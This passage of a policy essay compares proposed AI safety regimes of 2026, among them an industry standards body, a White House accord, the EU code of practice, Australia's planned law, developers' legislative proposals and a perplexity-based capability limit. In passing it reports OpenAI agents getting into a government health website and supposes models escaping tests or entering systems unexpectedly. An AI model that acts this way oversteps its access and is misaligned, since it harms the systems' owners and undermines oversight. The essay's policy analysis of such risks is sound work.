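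Nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. Unlike a brokerage firm that FINRA expels, a developer that SAFA expelled could stay in business. However, members could agree by contract to put up a deposit that they would lose if they cheated. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer $50 million, and auditors catch six out of ten developers that skip it. With a deposit of $100 million, the expected loss would be $60 million, enough to make cheating unprofitable. Members could still leave when the contract ended.

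The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported that they launched it in October, but this remains unconfirmed. On 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, which suggests no common standard was yet in use.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, has wider membership. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. On 3 December they met members of President Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates for the first steps. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account:

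- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for introducing controls on how its models behave, including controls to stop them entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

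The dates improve on the 2023 White House commitments, because anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But they don't specify what the auditor will audit. Each company writes its own internal standards, so there could be six different minimums, and the auditor may start a month before the standard exists. An auditor that helped write the standard during that month would then be checking its own work.

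The companies also choose the auditors. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when plants no longer chose or paid them, but the December announcement includes no such arrangement. Some professional firms are already advising directors on the Accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for the accounting firm EY, recommends more active board oversight. A firm that both advised a board and audited the company would risk losing both sets of fees if it wrote a critical report.

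The Accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that broke its commitments might still face FTC action, as the Cato Institute has argued, or a shareholder lawsuit if it had misled investors about its compliance. Both threats are more effective against a definite promise, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date, than against a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting.

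The Accord's main advantage over SAFA is that Meta signed it, but Meta's signature also suggests that the Accord requires little. Zuckerberg had reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, and he could sign the Accord because it doesn't create one.

The controls would do more about accidents than about deliberate misuse. The December announcement mentions only unexpected access, such as a model entering a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task. That doesn't include a model helping a criminal attack the same hospital, because the model is doing what its user asked. Each company could still cover both in its internal standards.

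### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it describes one way to meet a legal requirement. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other means. Following the code doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity with the Act, though following a harmonised standard can.

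Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 of them to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and other participants could comment. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Campaigners, including Corporate Europe Observatory, complained that these gave developers better access than everyone else. The complaint is reasonable, but developers had less control than they do in the European standards committee JTC 21, where their employees can write the drafts. The experts finished about ten weeks late, whereas many of JTC 21's standards are more than a year late.

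The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", as the Act calls it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. This requirement protects outsiders such as the hospital in the earlier example.

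The developer decides how much of each risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office before release. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions, such as when it can't find qualified ones. It has 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm.

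The code doesn't set a common limit on risk, so two developers could accept different levels. But the AI Office can compare their reports and ask why one accepts a risk that the other rejects. Over time, that could produce a common limit without a committee having to agree on one.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million. If breaking the rules saved that developer €50 million, a full fine would deter it even if the Commission caught only one violation in ten.

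These powers are only four months old, and the Commission has never regulated this kind of product. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so the company has to prove that it complies in some other way.

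### Australia's plan

Australia plans to put the duties themselves into law. On 10 November 2026 the government announced mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out what the companies would have to do:

- protect their models at every stage of development and use
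- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish a safety framework and keep to good governance
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

On the same day, the government published recommendations from its review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. The review recommended considering compulsory reporting with deadlines. It also recommended that companies include near misses in the information they share.

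It also recommended exploring limits on how the government could use what a company reported against that company. American pilots who report their own mistakes already have similar protection. The government accepted the recommendation but didn't mention them in its plan for the new law. Such limits would make the most sense for near misses and unintentional failures. A company that knew about a dangerous fault and hid it shouldn't be able to escape a penalty by reporting it after an accident.

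The government hasn't defined a frontier company or a serious risk, or said how large the penalties would be or when the duties would start. It has chosen who will check and punish companies before deciding what they must achieve. That order has advantages, because a regulator with technical staff can help set the threshold, but it still leaves developers plenty of time to lobby for a weak one.

Enforcement would also be hard for a country of Australia's size. The first duty covers development, most of which takes place abroad, so Australian inspectors would need access to American offices and data centres. A developer might leave the Australian market rather than delay a worldwide release. Australia would be in a stronger position if it accepted the same tests as Europe and Britain, because a developer could then satisfy several governments at once, as an aircraft maker can.

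### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from government

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays on what should come next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

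1. Developers must assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or testers it has licensed must test and audit the models. An authority could stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators must have almost the same access inside a company as its employees.
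4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the authority could extend the wait.
5. A model that reaches a certain level of ability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authority could stop its training or use.

Amodei's plan would regulate models before release, which none of the American arrangements clearly does. This matters because an unreleased model can escape from a test or help its developer build a more dangerous successor.

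The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before developers use it to improve AI further. But the rule would need a definition of "much more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by making ten small upgrades that each fell below the threshold but added up to a large change. Aviation regulators similarly missed the combined effect of several changes to the 737 MAX. The authority could detect cumulative changes by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

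Anthropic itself will try a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it will still use new models for security and safety research. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that this is less than Amodei wants the law to require. It is at most a quarter of the proposed period. Companies can sincerely ask for a law that requires more than they would do alone, because a 90-day wait hurts a developer much more if its rivals don't wait too.

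Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. He argues that a larger American lead would give developers room to be careful. That lead would relieve some pressure from Chinese rivals, but not the pressure that American developers put on one another.

His proposal would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Developers would also remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. This is better than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the draft also set such a high threshold for blocking a model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft, and the new version will show what it is prepared to lobby for.

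In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles. The first is a limit on AI's intelligence relative to people's. This limit could rise as safety research improves and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want companies to keep competing, but under common standards so that a careful developer doesn't fall behind. They cite OpenAI's pause in September, which they say put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

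Altman and Brockman wrote less than Amodei about how a government would enforce these limits. They said society should decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. That is right, but a few companies will decide by default unless a public body has the authority to stop them.

### A limit based on prediction

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure such limits. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

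Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. (He doesn't specify the base, but natural logarithms are usual.) The measure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a newer model that solved open problems in mathematics. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

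Pachocki expects further dramatic abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, when the probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the tools now used to find warning signs in a model's written reasoning.

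The proposed limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a certificate for good management, because a developer could measure perplexity during training and the limit could take effect before the model was ready to use. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. If researchers found a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a limit on computing power would allow a better model than before, but a limit on perplexity would not.

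Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Developers use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other developers can't use to test their own models. A public body could make the figures comparable by keeping a secret set of texts and measuring every developer's model on it.

Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training. It doesn't fall when a model learns to reason step by step, though that makes the model far more capable. Suppose the limit is 0.70. One developer has a model at 0.72 with excellent reasoning, and another has a model at 0.69 with hardly any. Only the second would have to stop, even if the first was more dangerous. Developers near the limit would also have a reason to shift effort into training that doesn't lower perplexity.

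Another problem is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.64 would remove 60% of what was left. Equal drops in score could therefore bring increasingly large gains in ability, so later limits might need to be closer together.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A METR employee he quotes wasn't sure it was the right measure for controlling the pace of AI, but thought it much better than computing power alone. OpenAI also wants to use it with other tests. A perplexity threshold would probably work best as a trigger for a full examination, since a model on either side of it could be dangerous.

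Competition law is another reason to specify the milestone carefully. A limit that each developer could cross once its own safeguards passed an outside test would act as a minimum standard, but a limit that held every developer back until the whole industry was ready would look more like an agreed slowdown.

### The arrangements compared

Amodei's proposal is the most detailed of the developers' plans for a law, so the table includes it with the four main arrangements.

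| | SAFA (planned) | White House Accord | EU code | Australia's plan | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Three developers so far | Each company, for itself | Independent experts, with comments from developers and others | The government | Congress and a public authority |
| Threshold | Not yet set | No common threshold | Each developer sets its own and justifies it | Not yet set | Would depend on a model's abilities; not yet set |
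| Who checks | Certified auditors, possibly SAFA too | An auditor the company hires, and its board | The AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | A new regulator and independent evaluators | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies |
| After a breach | Nothing announced | No set penalty | Fines of up to 3% of revenue under the AI Act, or withdrawal from the market | "Significant penalties" | An order to stop training, use or release |
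| Who is covered | Undecided; probably not Meta at first | Six signatories | Signatories, though the Act also binds others | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Developers at or near the frontier |
| Left to competition | Undecided | The level of safety itself | How developers meet their duties, and any extra safety | Safety above the legal minimum | Safety above the minimum, but not skipping the wait |

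None of the five proposals yet sets a common limit on danger. The EU code comes closest to a working minimum standard because a public body receives the evidence and can punish a developer that falls short. Amodei's proposed law would give an authority stronger powers over unreleased models, but it is only an outline so far. The Accord will produce results soonest, but they will mostly be appointments, meetings and documents.

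### The critics, and the case for acting now

Some critics think no safety standard would be enough for the most powerful systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar responds to Amodei's essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that AI can be safe and bring great benefits.

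OpenAI's essay is closer to the ban than it may appear. Altman and Brockman accept that people might lose control of a vastly superior AI even if its developers had aligned it perfectly, and they would limit how intelligent AI can become for now. They disagree with Casar mainly about whether such a limit should ever rise. Both policies would need the same things, including a way to measure whether an AI exceeds the limit and inspectors who could find a secret project.

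Other critics accept the need for standards but don't trust developers to write them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, disagrees with Trump's claim that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation can be a small part of a larger system but not a substitute for it. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests, encourage competition and protect personal data. Amodei partly agrees. He warned that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

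Some in the industry worry that SAFA will become an entry barrier and exclude open-model developers from its work. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from giving many people access to AI rather than from technical barriers. This is plausible for some software flaws, because defenders with good models can find and fix them. Wide access helps less when a hospital takes months to install a fix, or when a model assists with a biological weapon.

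A fair standard would require the same result from open and closed models but allow different ways of achieving it. A company that lets people download its model can't monitor or withdraw it afterwards, so it should have to show that the model remains safe after users remove its safeguards. Open-model developers should help write the test for this, since they know best what users can change.

Supporters of SAFA and the Accord can reply that a voluntary standard now is better than a law that may not pass. Stanton reports that legislation has largely stalled in the United States. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. By the time a law passed, developers might have released several more generations of models. A private standard could also give Congress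 a tested text to adopt.

A voluntary standard can make a law less likely. Companies can point to it as proof that they are already dealing with the problem, and, like the brokers' association in the earlier model, they may do just enough to avoid government regulation.

Whether a voluntary standard does more good than harm depends heavily on its quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose a law would remove 80% of a danger and has a 30% chance of passing, so the expected reduction without a voluntary standard is 24%. A voluntary standard that removed 20% of the danger until a law replaced it would do more good than harm unless it cut the law's chance of passing to below about 7%. A standard that removed only 5% of the danger would do more harm than good if it cut that chance to below about 25%.

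Nobody knows the real numbers, but the Accord and the plan for SAFA currently look more like the 5% standard. Neither has a common threshold or a set penalty. SAFA's founders could improve the odds by supporting a law putting a public agency above it, and by publishing SAFA's test results so that Congress could see whether the standard was working. The companies that signed the Accord could act sooner. When they announce their auditors at the end of December, they could also publish the auditors' fees, what the auditors will have access to, and who can dismiss them.
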